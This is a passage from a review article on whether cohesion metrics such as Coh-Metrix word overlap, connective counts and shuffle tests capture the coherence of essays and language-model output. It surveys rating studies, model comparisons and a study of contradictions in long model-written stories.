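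Twelve raters scored the essays without knowing which ones the expert had revised. The revisions raised the average coherence rating from 3.59 to 3.87 on the six-point scale, and the average quality rating from 2.69 to 2.92. The expert also corrected spelling before revising, so part of the gain could come from the corrected spelling if the unrevised essays kept their errors.

Agreement may also depend on what raters are asked to judge. In 2016, Crossley and McNamara measured coherence with an item called "continuity", which covers how well ideas connect within and between paragraphs. In their 2010 paper, they had treated that item as a rating of cohesion and used "reader orientation" for coherence. Raters who look for connections between ideas may notice added links more readily than raters who judge how easy an essay is to understand.

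The averages for the four versions, taken over both essay topics, are:

| Version | Sentence overlap | Paragraph overlap | Rated coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.144 | 0.179 | 3.47 |
| Student added paragraphs | 0.147 | 0.224 | 3.71 |
| Expert added links | 0.155 | 0.205 | 3.85 |
| Both | 0.165 | 0.248 | 3.88 |

Across the individual texts, paragraph overlap correlated with rated coherence at 0.47 and sentence overlap at only 0.12. But in the table, having students write more raised paragraph overlap more than having an expert add links did, although the expert's links raised the coherence rating more. Of the two measures, only sentence overlap ranks the four versions in the same order as the raters did. Much of the 0.47 correlation may therefore come from how much the students wrote, or how they divided it into paragraphs. The correlation also rests on only 35 writers, who each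 supplied eight of the 280 texts.

The expert's revisions improved ratings, yet across essays by different writers, more links often went with lower ratings. Both can be true at once, as these invented figures for three writers show:

| Writer | Overlap before | Rating before | Overlap after | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Average | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
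| Strong | 0.4 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.3 |

Adding links raises every writer's rating by 0.3 points. But both before and after the revision, the essay with the most overlap has the lowest rating, and the correlation across writers is −1. The average writer's essay has 0.1 less overlap than the weak writer's, which lowers its rating by 0.3 points, but the average writer's greater skill raises it by 1.3, so it is rated 1 point higher.

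Crossley and McNamara give a similar explanation for the difference between their own results. The number of cohesive links writers use depends on many other things about them, which the experiment held constant.

The two studies disagree about repeated words, but they may not conflict on pronouns. When the expert changed "This is important" to "Showering is important", the revision repeated a noun but removed a reference back to an earlier sentence. If fewer such references make an essay clearer, anaphoric reference should correlate negatively with coherence, as it did in 2010.

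### Larger collections of essays

A meta-analysis, *L2 writing and its internal correlates*, combines 103 studies of people writing in a second language, with 15,537 participants in all. It compares five kinds of objective measure with ratings of writing performance:

| Kind of measure | Average correlation with writing performance |
|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.57 |
| Accuracy | 0.48 |
| Vocabulary | 0.30 |
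| Sentence complexity | 0.27 |
| Cohesion | 0.20 |

Cohesion accounts for the least variation in performance, about 4 per cent. When people rated aspects of the writing, including its cohesion and coherence, the ratings for every aspect had an average correlation with performance of at least 0.67. Halo effects could inflate those correlations, but human judgements of cohesion are still much more strongly related to performance than counts of links are.

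Part of the gap may come from miscounting connectives. Lu and Hu point out that *since* can mark a time or a reason, and that *once* is often not a connective. They wrote 34 indices that use the grammar of each sentence to identify connectives and the relations they mark. They tested these and 25 existing connective indices on 3,911 argumentative essays by school pupils learning English in the United States. Only three of the existing indices had a significant and meaningful correlation with ratings of cohesion, compared with 23 of the new ones.

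This should have been an easy test for the old indices, because the raters were scoring cohesion and the rubric listed transitional words and phrases as a feature of the best essays. If most connective counts fail to predict a rating that is partly about connectives, there is little reason to trust them as measures of coherence. The new indices show that better language processing can somewhat improve predictions of rated cohesion, but an index that predicts rated cohesion may not predict coherence.

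The essays came from a corpus that Crossley, Tian and colleagues describe in *The English Language Learner Insight, Proficiency and Skills Evaluation (ELLIPSE) Corpus*. Two trained raters scored each essay. Their chance-corrected agreement on cohesion was 0.56 (1 would be perfect), below the 0.60 that the team had required during training. The team then used a statistical model to find essays with erratic ratings and removed 2,408 of the original 8,890, or 27 per cent.

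Removing the essays that raters disagreed about makes sense for a corpus meant for training scoring software. But it also means that metrics aren't tested on some of the texts that people found hardest to judge consistently. An evaluator comparing two models on a fixed set of prompts can't discard a quarter of the reports because raters disagreed about them.

Good essays can differ in style, but the studies so far mostly look for one relationship between each feature and quality. Morris, Crossley and colleagues (2025) question this approach in *Distinguishing Effective Writing Styles in the PERSUADE Corpus*. They used a clustering algorithm to group 4,170 high-scoring persuasive essays by American school pupils according to their linguistic features. Four groups fitted best, which the researchers call structured, conversational, reportive and academic. A smaller study of 148 essays, which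 they set out to replicate, had also found four styles, and greater cohesion was typical of only one of them.

A clustering algorithm will divide essays into groups even if the differences between them are gradual, so the finding of four groups may not mean much. It is still plausible that some good writers use many links and others use few. If so, the average correlation between links and quality will be weak, and some good essays will get low cohesion scores because of their style.

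### From student essays to model output

Most of these essays are between about 350 and 750 words long, and their topics require no special knowledge. A model-written report may be ten times as long, and people often ask for one because they don't know the subject. If Crossley and McNamara are right that their raters didn't need cohesive links because they knew the topics, such links should matter more to readers of these reports. The correlations could then be higher than in the essay studies, or change sign.

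The kind of task also matters. Morris and colleagues cite a study of an English test for foreign students in which cohesion predicted scores better when writers had to draw on a source text than when they wrote from their own knowledge. Summarising forty files, as a model might, is more like writing from a source text, but most of the essay studies here had writers use their own knowledge.

If differences in writing skill caused the negative correlations, they are also unlikely to hold unchanged for text written by language models. In student essays, heavy repetition may go with a small vocabulary and frequent grammatical errors. Current language models rarely have either problem, so repetition in their reports probably has other causes, such as a technical subject or a prompt that asks for consistent terms. Student essays can't show whether those causes go with better or worse coherence.

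The difference between comparing writers and comparing drafts carries over most safely to language models. Like two students, two models may differ in how many links they use for reasons unrelated to how easy their writing is to follow. The 2016 experiment is closer to taking one model's report, adding links and asking readers to rate both versions. Higher ratings for the version with added links would be a reason to revise the report, but they wouldn't justify ranking the two models by their overlap scores.

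Researchers need to measure rater agreement again for long reports, because it varies with the texts and the raters and limits how closely any metric can correlate with the ratings. Suppose a metric correlates at 0.4 with the coherence ratings of one person per report. If two such raters would correlate at 0.37, the highest correlation a metric could reach is 0.61, and 0.4 is about two-thirds of that. If they would correlate at 0.81, the maximum rises to 0.9, and 0.4 is less than half of it.

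## What have cohesion tools found in text written by language models?

Researchers have been running model output through Coh-Metrix since shortly after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Most studies compare a model's texts with those written by people or by another model, and report which indices differ.

A difference in index scores between two sets of texts can support three conclusions. Any index that reliably separates the sets is enough to show that they differ in style. To show that one set is more cohesive, researchers need indices that count links, and they have to rule out length as the reason for the difference. To show that one set is more coherent, they need evidence from readers. Several studies draw conclusions about coherence from an index alone.

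### ChatGPT in its first months

Seals and Shalin (2023), in *Long-form analogies generated by chatGPT lack human-like psycholinguistic properties*, tested whether a program could tell ChatGPT's analogies from students'. They had 31 analogies by biochemistry students and 51 by ChatGPT, each explaining either glycolysis (how cells break down sugar) or enzyme kinetics (how fast enzymes work). The students' analogies averaged 25 sentences and ChatGPT's seven. Because length alone would have identified the writer, the researchers ran Coh-Metrix on each sentence separately. A classifier trained on 78 features identified the writer with a balanced accuracy of 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Accuracy was still 0.89 after they removed every feature related to length.

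This is good evidence of a difference in style, but very little evidence about cohesion. A single sentence has no adjacent sentence to compare it with, so the formula for local overlap becomes 0 divided by 0. The researchers identified referential cohesion as one of the informative features, but on single sentences it can't have reflected words that recur from one sentence to the next.

*Cohesion and Coherence in Essays Generated by ChatGPT* (Ismail, 2023) did involve readers, though very few. The study used two assignments from an Egyptian university, one comparing the heroines of two novels and one comparing apples and oranges. For each, Ismail took the best student's essay, a version of that essay that ChatGPT had improved, and an essay ChatGPT wrote itself. The course teachers graded ChatGPT's own essays without knowing their source.

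| Assignment | Best student | ChatGPT | Student's essay, improved by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Apples and oranges | 7 | 8 | 9.5 |

Ismail also analysed the six essays with Coh-Metrix and concluded that ChatGPT can match human writing in cohesion and coherence. Six essays are too few to show whether the Coh-Metrix scores correlate with the grades, and the grades covered much more than coherence. For example, the literature teacher took a mark off ChatGPT's essay for missing citations and a mark off the student's for missing supporting ideas, and no cohesion index measures either of these.

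### Twenty stories by ChatGPT and Grok

Hilmi and Saadani Hassani (2026), in *Cohesion and Coherence in AI-generated Narrative Texts*, compared two newer models with each other. In October 2025 they gave ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 the same ten prompts, each asking for a 500-word story, such as one about a sailor who survives a shipwreck. They scored the stories on ten Coh-Metrix indices. Eight of these were kinds of overlap, with these medians:

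| Overlap | ChatGPT, local | ChatGPT, global | Grok, local | Grok, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 0.048 | 0.112 | 0.065 | 0.143 |
| Arguments | 0.229 | 0.307 | 0.250 | 0.301 |
| Stems | 0.061 | 0.146 | 0.094 | 0.173 |
| Content words | 0.040 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.044 |

None of the differences between the models was statistically significant. In every row of the table, for both models, local overlap is lower than global overlap, a pattern the paper doesn't discuss. It probably comes from ordinary storytelling. If a writer names the sailor in one sentence and says *he* in the next, the two sentences share no noun, but the name comes back a few sentences later. Treating overlap as coherence would therefore lead to the probably mistaken conclusion that these sentences fit their neighbours worse than they fit the rest of the story.

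The models did differ in temporal connectives such as *then* and *after*. ChatGPT used a median of 25.1 per 1,000 words and Grok 18.15. When each ChatGPT story is paired with each Grok story, ChatGPT's has the higher rate in about 93 of the 100 pairs, though the difference is only three or four words in a 500-word story. Grok kept more consistently to one tense, but that difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

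Connectives are explicit links, so the study supports a narrow claim about cohesion as well as one about style. Hilmi and Saadani Hassani also suggest that readers would find characters equally easy to follow in both models' stories, that Grok's stories are easier to process, and that teachers might give ChatGPT's to less skilled readers and Grok's to skilled ones, but no readers took part in the study. The lack of a significant difference in overlap doesn't show that the models are equal, because ten stories from each is a small sample. The researchers also used a test that treats the stories as unrelated. Comparing the two stories written for each prompt would have removed differences between topics and made a real difference between the models easier to detect.

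### People and models describe the same pictures

*Humans vs Vision-Language Models* (Ilinykh, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares stories that people had already written about 60 sequences of film images with stories that five models wrote about the same images. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, InternVL3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL. The researchers scored each story on five measures, rescaled the scores and averaged them into a "narrative coherence score". In the table, a segment is the part of a story about one picture.

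| Measure | What raises the score | People | Range of the five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | Many mentions of few people and things | 0.77 | 0.58–0.73 |
| Variety of relations | Different kinds of relation between segments | 0.46 | 0.35–0.43 |
| Topic switching | A new topic in the next segment | 0.43 | 0.26–0.38 |
| Character persistence | Characters who recur across segments | 0.39 | 0.08–0.38 |
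| Visual grounding | Mentions that match the characters pictured | 0.45 | 0.15–0.58 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.32–0.46 |

People scored highest on every measure except visual grounding, and their average was significantly higher than every model's. But two of the measures are questionable, so the scores may not mean that people's stories were more coherent.

One is coreference, for which a program groups all mentions of the same person or thing into a chain. If a story has *C* chains with an average of *S* mentions each, its score before rescaling is *S*/*C*. A 75-word story with four chains of five mentions scores 5/4, or 1.25. If it continues for another 75 words with four new people or things, each mentioned five times, the score drops to 5/8, although the second half has as many links as the first. The human stories averaged 76 words, with about one chain per 20 words, and the models' stories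 averaged 177 words, with about one per 30.

The researchers later collected longer human stories, averaging 165 words. They gave the human writers and the models the same, more detailed instructions. The coreference score for the human stories fell from 0.79 to 0.69, close to GPT-4o's 0.66. Because the instructions also changed, length may not fully explain the drop.

The other is topic switching, where a change of topic counts in a story's favour, whereas most cohesion measures count it against a text. Enkvist's passage about a Ford, Black English and a cat would score very well on it. The researchers reason, sensibly, that a good story moves forward, but a switch rate can't distinguish moving forward from drifting off topic. The choice also affects the ranking, since subtracting each topic score from 1 before averaging puts GPT-4o (0.54) slightly ahead of the people (0.53).

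The evidence on the variety of relations is more persuasive. A program labelled how each segment related to the next when the text gave no connective. About 14 per cent of these relations were causal in the human stories, compared with under 2 per cent in those of every model. The models mostly moved from one picture to the next by time or addition. A count of connectives would miss this difference. Readers may well find a story with causes easier to connect into a whole, which would be worth testing.

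With the detailed instructions, the averages were 0.48 for people and 0.46 for GPT-4o. These exclude six of the 60 sequences, which the researchers dropped because a classifier had flagged at least one human story in each as probably AI-written. Dropping them guards against paid writers who use a chatbot, but it can also remove genuine human stories that resemble a model's, which would exaggerate the difference.

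### How a difference becomes "more coherent"

Ilinykh and colleagues say in their discussion that humans and models organise narrative information differently, and that they did not set out to show that humans do better on every measure. Later accounts are less careful. Lappin, a co-author of the study, describes human narrative as "more cohesive" in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) and suggests that this may reflect deeper understanding. *Humans vs vision language models*, a news item from Queen Mary University of London, reports that the human descriptions "have more coherence".

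Lappin relies partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each next word. Measured with Qwen3-VL, the human stories had a perplexity of 13.6 and the models' stories 3.1 to 4.3, so the human stories were much less predictable. High perplexity alone isn't evidence of understanding, though, because a random list of words is even less predictable.

The study provides good evidence of a difference in style, but its evidence on cohesion is mixed because of the stories' lengths and what is counted as good in the average. It has no evidence from readers about coherence. The researchers suggest that readers may struggle to detect the differences because the models write so fluently. If so, they may find the stories equally coherent even if the scores are far apart.

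### Words that recur

Newer models seem to repeat words less than people do. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) compared 120 model texts, averaging 466 words, with 240 human texts averaging 273. On its measure of words repeated close together, the human texts averaged 16.4 and the model texts 6.9. Text with vocabulary this varied will tend to score low on local overlap, even if each sentence follows well from the one before.

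Maisto (2025), in *Collaborative Storytelling and LLM*, found an extreme difference in role-playing games, in which players make up a story together. Human sessions had a cohesion score of 0.105, while sessions written by language models scored only 0.007. The model sessions also had much greater lexical diversity. The fifteenfold difference in cohesion scores may not reflect how cohesive the sessions would seem to a reader, because the human sessions were speech, in which people repeat themselves and each other. Academic speech scored highest of all, at 0.212.

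A text can stay on a subject by using related words, such as *ship*, *masts* and *seas*, as well as by repeating the same word. Cavazza (2025), in *Large Language Models Preserve Semantic Isotopies in Story Continuations*, looked for threads of such related words. Five models with 3 to 27 billion parameters each continued 10,000 very short stories. The openings averaged 45 words and the continuations 134. GPT-4o then extracted the main thread from each completed story. On average, this thread covered about the same proportion of the opening as of the continuation.

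This supports the claim about lexical cohesion that small models stay on the subject for at least about another hundred words. The result depends on GPT-4o, which correctly labelled 69 per cent of the threads in a test set from published linguistic analyses. Cavazza also left out the few threads that missed the opening, and about 6 per cent of the rest as outliers. Staying on the subject is weak evidence of coherence, since a continuation can keep to ships and seas while contradicting the opening.

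*Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing*, which used TAACO to compare abstracts from two periods, can't separate the effect of model-written text from other changes in academic style.

### Cohesion as a measure of quality

Some developers report cohesion scores as evidence that their systems write well. Barla and de Berardinis (2026), in *Competency Questions as Executable Plans*, built a system that tells museum visitors about Live Aid, the 1985 charity concerts. It retrieves facts from a database and passes them to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which writes the story. They compared three retrieval methods, with stories for two imagined visitors, a novice and an enthusiast. The content of a story depends on the visitor, but the scoring method is the same for both.

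Their local score is the share of neighbouring sentences whose Jaccard similarity lies between 0.15 and 0.65. Jaccard similarity is the number of words two sentences share, divided by the number of different words in the two combined. Two sentences with eight different content words each must share at least three to count as linked, because sharing two gives a similarity of 2/14, or 0.14, while sharing three gives 3/13, or 0.23. The upper limit is a good idea because it stops a story from scoring well by repeating the same sentence.

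The global score combines this with four other quantities:

$$\text{global} = 0.35L + 0.25E + 0.15B + 0.15T + 0.10R$$

*L* is the local score, *E* how people and things carry over between sentences, *B* the rate of bridging relations, *T* the consistency of time order and *R* the stability of references. For medium-length stories, the results were:

| What the system retrieves | Global cohesion (Emma, Luca) | Sentences supported by the evidence (Emma, Luca) |
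|---|---|---|
| Separate facts | 0.517, 0.515 | 74%, 76% |
| Facts and short press summaries | 0.551, 0.535 | 68%, 66% |
| A connected network of facts | 1.000, 1.000 | 17%, 33% |

The formula can't produce the perfect scores, which the paper attributes to the rigorous flow that the connected network gives the story. Emma's stories had a local score of 0.417 with this method, which contributes 0.35 × 0.417, or 0.146, to the total. If the other four quantities were perfect, they would add 0.65, for a total of 0.796. The results caption describes the scores as cosine similarities, so the program may have computed something other than the formula.

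The method with perfect cohesion also had by far the least support for its sentences. Barla and de Berardinis think this is probably because their check handles summaries badly. That is possible, but until someone improves the check, a museum that chose by cohesion would get the version with the least evidence behind it. Barla and de Berardinis leave a study with human judges to future work, so no reader judgments yet support the claim that this method gives more "narrative coherence".

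Other work also uses score names that don't match what the scores measure. *Narrative-UFET* (2026) reports cosine similarity between sentence vectors as "Discourse Coherence", for generated stories of under 15 sentences. Liu et al. (2026) trained a model to write picture stories with recurring characters, and proposed measures of how richly characters and references to them recur. Their model scored better on these measures than earlier systems. This shows that the training worked and is reasonable evidence of greater cohesion, but readers would have to judge whether the stories became easier to follow.

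### Studies that include ratings

Maisto (2026), in *Towards a Linguistic Evaluation of Narratives*, compared 33 linguistic features of 1,056 short stories with people's ratings of the stories. People wrote 96 of the stories, and older programs such as GPT-2 wrote the rest. The features included connectives, repeated content words and the similarity of neighbouring sentences. The best version of a score based on these features took a story's similarity to prize-winning novels such as *Beloved* and subtracted its similarity to *Twilight*, similar bestsellers and self-published romances.

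This score had a rank correlation of 0.345 with the ratings, while the best LLM judge reached 0.25. The 0.345 is probably too high, because Maisto tuned the weights to fit these same ratings. The ratings also averaged six qualities, including surprise and empathy, so this isn't a correlation with coherence. Maisto reduced the weight of six of the eight connective counts because short stories often contain no connectives of a given kind, so cohesion may have contributed little.

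Hilmi and Saadani Hassani's literature review describes two studies that collected ratings of coherence itself, with opposite results. Herbold and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT's argumentative essays received higher ratings than high school students' essays, although ChatGPT used fewer connectives. Ripoll Y Schmitz and Sonnleitner (2025) found that human-written passages for reading tests received higher ratings than AI-written ones, especially for informative passages. The results may differ because reading test passages are usually written by people with more practice than high school students.

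### Why the findings conflict

The same review covers Zhou and colleagues (2023), Guo and colleagues (2023) and Emara (2025), who also compared ChatGPT with people. Together with Herbold's study and Maisto's role-playing games, they give no consistent answer about which side uses more links:

| Study | People's texts | Measure | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | Chinese learners' English | Referential cohesion | ChatGPT |
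| Zhou | Chinese learners' English | Deep cohesion | Learners |
| Guo | Experts' answers to questions | Conjunctions | ChatGPT |
| Herbold | High school essays | Connectives | Students |
| Emara | Non-native students' retold stories | Cohesive markers | Students |
| Maisto (2025) | Role-playing sessions | Cohesion score | People |

These results may be compatible. In Zhou's study, two indices gave opposite results for the same comparison, so a claim that one text is "more cohesive" needs to specify which links it means. The studies also differ in genre and in the writers' skill. An expert answering a medical question and a student retelling a folk tale use *therefore* and *then* differently, and learners may rely on a few connectives they know well.

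The age of the model also matters. In the stories from the GPT-2 era, Maisto found that the human texts were about twice as lexically diverse as the generated ones (196 against 92). In the role-playing games, which used newer models, the generated text was more than twice as diverse as the human players' text (19.8 against 8.2, on a related scale). If repetition has fallen this much, a finding about overlap in old model output may not hold for current models.

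The same model can score differently when its instructions change. With the more detailed instructions for the picture stories, Llama 4 Scout's average rose from 0.32 to 0.38, while the human average fell slightly. The rise is about as large as the original gap between GPT-4o and the human writers.

Length is the easiest of these factors to control, and it differed greatly in several of the studies. The models wrote more than twice as much as the people about the pictures, but less than a third as much as the biochemistry students. Asking for the same number of words, as Hilmi and Saadani Hassani did, removes most of the problem. Their scores still aren't a baseline for long reports, because neighbouring pairs make up a smaller share of the pairs in global overlap as a text gets longer. The share is 5 per cent in a 500-word story with 40 sentences and 0.8 per cent in a 5,000-word report with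 250 sentences, so the report's score depends almost entirely on how often distant passages use the same words.

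## Which failures of coherence do cohesion scores miss?

A cohesion score can change only if an input to its formula changes, so we can derive some of the failures it will miss from the formula alone, without collecting texts or ratings. The easiest to derive involve sentence order.

### The same sentences in another order

A 5,000-word report keeps exactly the same scores for global overlap, connective incidence and causal cohesion when its sentences are shuffled, because shuffling does not change the words or the set of sentence pairs.

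Local overlap does depend on order, but it can move in the wrong direction. In its original order, the flood passage has a local overlap of 1/3. In the order 3–1–2–4, it reads:

> They had found nothing wrong. The river flooded the town in March. Engineers had inspected the levee along the river a month earlier. The town has since raised the levee by two metres.

A reader can't tell who *they* refers to, and may not connect the engineers with the finding that nothing was wrong. But two of the three pairs of neighbouring sentences now share a noun, so local overlap doubles to 2/3.

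Many other orders do the same. Sentence 3 shares no noun with the others, so local overlap is 2/3 whenever it comes first or last and 1/3 whenever it comes in between. Of the 24 possible orders, 12 score 2/3 and 12 score 1/3, an average of 1/2. Global overlap is also 1/2, and this is no coincidence. In a random order, every pair of sentences is equally likely to end up side by side, so for any text

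$$\text{average local overlap over all orders} = \text{global overlap}$$

If a text's local overlap is lower than its global overlap, shuffling its sentences will on average raise the local score. The stories by ChatGPT and Grok that Hilmi and Saadani Hassani analysed had this pattern. Shuffling a typical ChatGPT story would roughly double its local noun overlap, provided that the global figure covers all pairs of sentences in the story.

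The entity score does slightly better on the flood passage. It falls from 0.25 to 0.21 when the sentences are shuffled, because the engineers are no longer mentioned in consecutive sentences. But if the software had failed to match *they* to the engineers, the original would have scored only 0.08, and the shuffled version would have looked like an improvement.

### A false link and a missing one

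Adding one word can reverse a claim without affecting any overlap. The sentences "The vaccine is safe for children. Doctors recommend the vaccine for children." share two nouns. If the first sentence says that the vaccine is *not* safe, the doctors' advice becomes baffling, but the overlap is the same. Changing a date from 1987 to 1978 or swapping the parties in "The company sued the union" also leaves noun overlap unchanged. An entity grid would record that the company had gone from subject to object, but it has no information about who actually sued.

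It is just as easy to write a coherent passage that scores low on overlap. In "The waiter brought the bill. Ana had left her wallet at home," no connective links the sentences, and they share no noun or stem, so their overlap is 0. Anyone who knows restaurants still infers that Ana can't pay. Replacing the second sentence with "The heron had a fish in its bill" raises the overlap to 1, because *bill* is a noun in both sentences, though with different meanings.

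LSA would probably find some similarity between the sentences about the waiter and the wallet, since *bill* and *wallet* both occur in texts about paying. But it uses a single vector for both meanings of *bill*, so it would also find a similarity between the sentences about the waiter and the heron.

The sentence "Ana couldn't pay the bill because she had left her wallet at home" would raise the overlap score from 0 to 1 and add a connective. It would help a reader who has never been to a restaurant, but the connection was already obvious to everyone else.

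### What length does to a score

A single sentence has less effect on local overlap as a text gets longer. Sentence 2 of the flood passage belongs to two of the three neighbouring pairs. In a story of 300 sentences, a sentence belongs to at most two of the 299 neighbouring pairs, so changing it can move the score by at most 2/299, or about 0.007. Global overlap is no more sensitive, because each sentence belongs to 299 of the 44,850 possible pairs, which is also about 0.7 per cent. If the changed sentence shows a character pouring tea after dying in the second chapter, readers may stop believing the story, but either score would change by no more than about 0.007.

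Length also creates a penalty for good organisation. Suppose a report has *n* sentences in *k* equal sections, each on a separate topic. Within a section, a share *g* of the sentence pairs have a noun in common, and sentences from different sections never do. Each section has *n*/*k* sentences, so

$$\text{global overlap} = g \times \frac{k \cdot \frac{n}{k}\left(\frac{n}{k}-1\right)/2}{n(n-1)/2} = g \times \frac{n/k-1}{n-1} \approx \frac{g}{k}$$

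With 250 sentences and *g* at 0.3, a report on one topic scores 0.30, one with five sections scores 0.059, and one with ten scores 0.029. Real sections are rarely so separate, since a report on flood defences, for example, will mention the river and the town throughout. If 5 per cent of the pairs from different sections match, the five-section report scores about 0.10, a third of the single-topic score.

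Global overlap would rank a report that repeats one point for twenty pages above a report that covers five aspects of a problem in turn. An evaluator could avoid penalizing the second report by computing the score within each section, but the score would then no longer compare sections with each other.

The divisions between sections barely affect local overlap, because only four of the 249 neighbouring pairs cross from one section to the next. Local overlap does detect one kind of disorder that global overlap misses. Suppose someone interleaves the five sections, printing the first sentence of each, then the second sentence of each, and so on, which makes the text unreadable. If neighbouring sentences within a section also match 30 per cent of the time, local overlap falls from about 0.30 to 0, while global overlap stays at 0.059.

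### The shuffle test

Computational linguists have long used sentence order to test their metrics. Barzilay and Lapata, in *Modeling Local Coherence*, checked whether the entity grid could tell a document from copies of it with the sentences in random order. Others adopted this shuffle test, and it became the most common perturbation test for coherence. A perturbation test damages a text in a known way and checks whether a metric's score changes. The shuffle test needs no human ratings because researchers assume that the original is more coherent than the copy.

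Guessing gives an accuracy of 50 per cent. Global overlap and connective incidence always give the original and the copy the same score, so they can't be used to choose between them. Plain word counts have the same problem, as *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) confirmed.

Similarity between neighbouring sentences is only modestly better than guessing at telling an original text from a jumbled copy. Asnani and Badlani (2026), in *Skeleton-based Coherence Modeling in Narratives*, trained a small network to score how well two sentences go together. It distinguished real neighbours from pairs containing a random sentence from another story 92.9 per cent of the time. When they averaged its scores over a whole story, the original scored higher than a jumbled copy only 69.6 per cent of the time. The stories had at most six sentences, so many neighbours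 stayed together by chance, and the gap might shrink in longer texts. Another likely reason for the gap is that a random sentence from another story is usually about something else, whereas every sentence in a jumbled story is still on the subject.

Networks trained on shuffled text do much better, at least when tested on shuffled text. In *Rethinking Coherence Modeling*, Mohiuddin, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2020) trained five coherence models on *Wall Street Journal* articles and shuffled copies of them. They tested these models on other shuffled articles and on translated news stories, where the models had to score a human translation above a machine's. They also trained and tested the same designs on articles with only three neighbouring sentences out of order.

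| Coherence model | Fully shuffled articles | Three sentences out of order | Human against machine translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity grid | 81.6% | 53.9% | 51.8% |
| Neural entity grid | 84.4% | 56.7% | 54.8% |
| Neural entity grid with word vectors | 88.5% | 58.2% | 49.3% |
| Transferable neural model | 91.8% | 66.3% | 48.7% |
| Unified neural model | 93.2% | 67.3% | 43.4% |

The model that did best on shuffled articles did worst on translations, where reversing its verdicts would have made it more accurate. The test may be partly at fault, because it assumes that the human translation is always more coherent. But in a sample of 100 cases, the people who ranked the translations strongly agreed that it was. Retraining on translations improved the results, so the models could learn something useful about translated text that they hadn't learned from shuffled articles.

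Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021) extended this criticism in *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* They trained RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model, on the shuffle test for less than ten minutes, and it reached 97.8 per cent accuracy on *Wall Street Journal* articles. They doubt that this made it a good judge of coherence and think it mostly learned to recognise shuffled text. For example, a shuffled article often opens with an unexplained pronoun or surname, and a program can learn such signs without following the argument.

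They recommend using the test only on models that have never trained on shuffled text. Under this rule, the medium-sized version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, gave the original a higher probability than the shuffled copy for 91.2 per cent of the articles.

Laban and colleagues then made the test harder by moving blocks of sentences instead of single ones. In a 20-sentence text with blocks of five, 16 of the 19 neighbouring pairs stay intact, so most of what a local metric measures is the same in both versions. GPT-2's average accuracy over news, legal texts and Reddit posts fell from 94.5 per cent with single sentences to 77.9 per cent with blocks of five. On Reddit posts alone it fell to 53.8 per cent. People still chose the right version of the news articles 94 per cent of the time, although larger blocks took them about 40 per cent longer. (The people were the researchers themselves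 and one hired proofreader, so this is a figure for careful readers.)

A coherence metric that fails the shuffle test has a serious fault, but passing is weaker evidence that the metric works, because language models seldom write sentences in random order. A long report from a current model is much more likely to read smoothly on every page but contain a claim on page 15 that contradicts one on page 3.

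### Contradictions in long stories

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, measured how often this happens in fiction. They gave models 2,000 prompts, each asking for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. A checking program built on OpenAI's o4-mini then searched each story for passages that might conflict, compared them in pairs, and quoted both sides of every contradiction it reported. The results for five of the models were:

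| Model | Average words per story | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.16 | 0.305 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.447 |

All of these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may do better. Even so, the checker found on average less than one contradiction per two stories from each of the five. Errors of fact and detail and errors in the timeline were among the most common.

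Dividing the number of errors by story length makes the comparison fairer, since longer stories generally contained more errors. GPT-5 and GPT-4o made the same number of errors per story, although GPT-5's stories were seven times as long. However, *ConWriter* (2026) notes that a longer story can also dilute a small number of errors. If the murderer in a detective story has an alibi in one chapter and not in another, the plot fails whether the story has 10,000 words or 20,000, but the error rate is half as high in the longer one. A single bad sentence likewise has less effect on the cohesion score of a longer text.

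The true rates are probably higher than those in the table. To test the checker, Li and colleagues had another model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors. The checker found 550 of them, and about 88 per cent of its reports were correct. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the true number is about 1.6 times the reported number (0.88/0.55). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that would mean about 0.8 errors per 10,000 words.

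Two professional novelists who read the same 200 stories found only 171 of the errors. They finished in two days at a dollar a story, so haste may explain some of this. But the result still makes it less clear what the checker measures, because a contradiction that a reader never notices doesn't make the text less coherent for that reader. Such a contradiction may still matter. Someone who doesn't notice that a report gives two different figures for the cost of a bridge could find the report perfectly coherent and leave with the wrong figure.

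These errors are hard to notice when the contradiction is far from the original fact. Li and colleagues recorded where each story established a fact and where it contradicted it. The average gap was 31 per cent of the story's length for contradictions about geography and 30 per cent for those about dates or times. In a 9,000-word story, 30 per cent is 2,700 words, or 180 sentences of fifteen words each. Confusions of perspective, such as slipping from *she* to *I*, had an average gap of only 5 per cent.

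An index that compares only neighbouring sentences cannot detect a contradiction between two sentences 180 apart. Global overlap does compare them, but the contradiction may raise the story's score. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a patient's file gives the name Michael Johnson, and the patient's identity card gives the name Robert Wilson. Both sentences contain the noun *name*, so the index records a link.

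### Why comparing sentences isn't enough

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested a program that recognises words like *not*, which might seem to solve this problem. They took published stories, mostly fairy tales and legends, and had a language model rewrite each one as though a fact from the first act were false. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. This often produced a plot hole, and people checked whether it had. The final set has 207 flawed stories and 207 originals, averaging 731 words.

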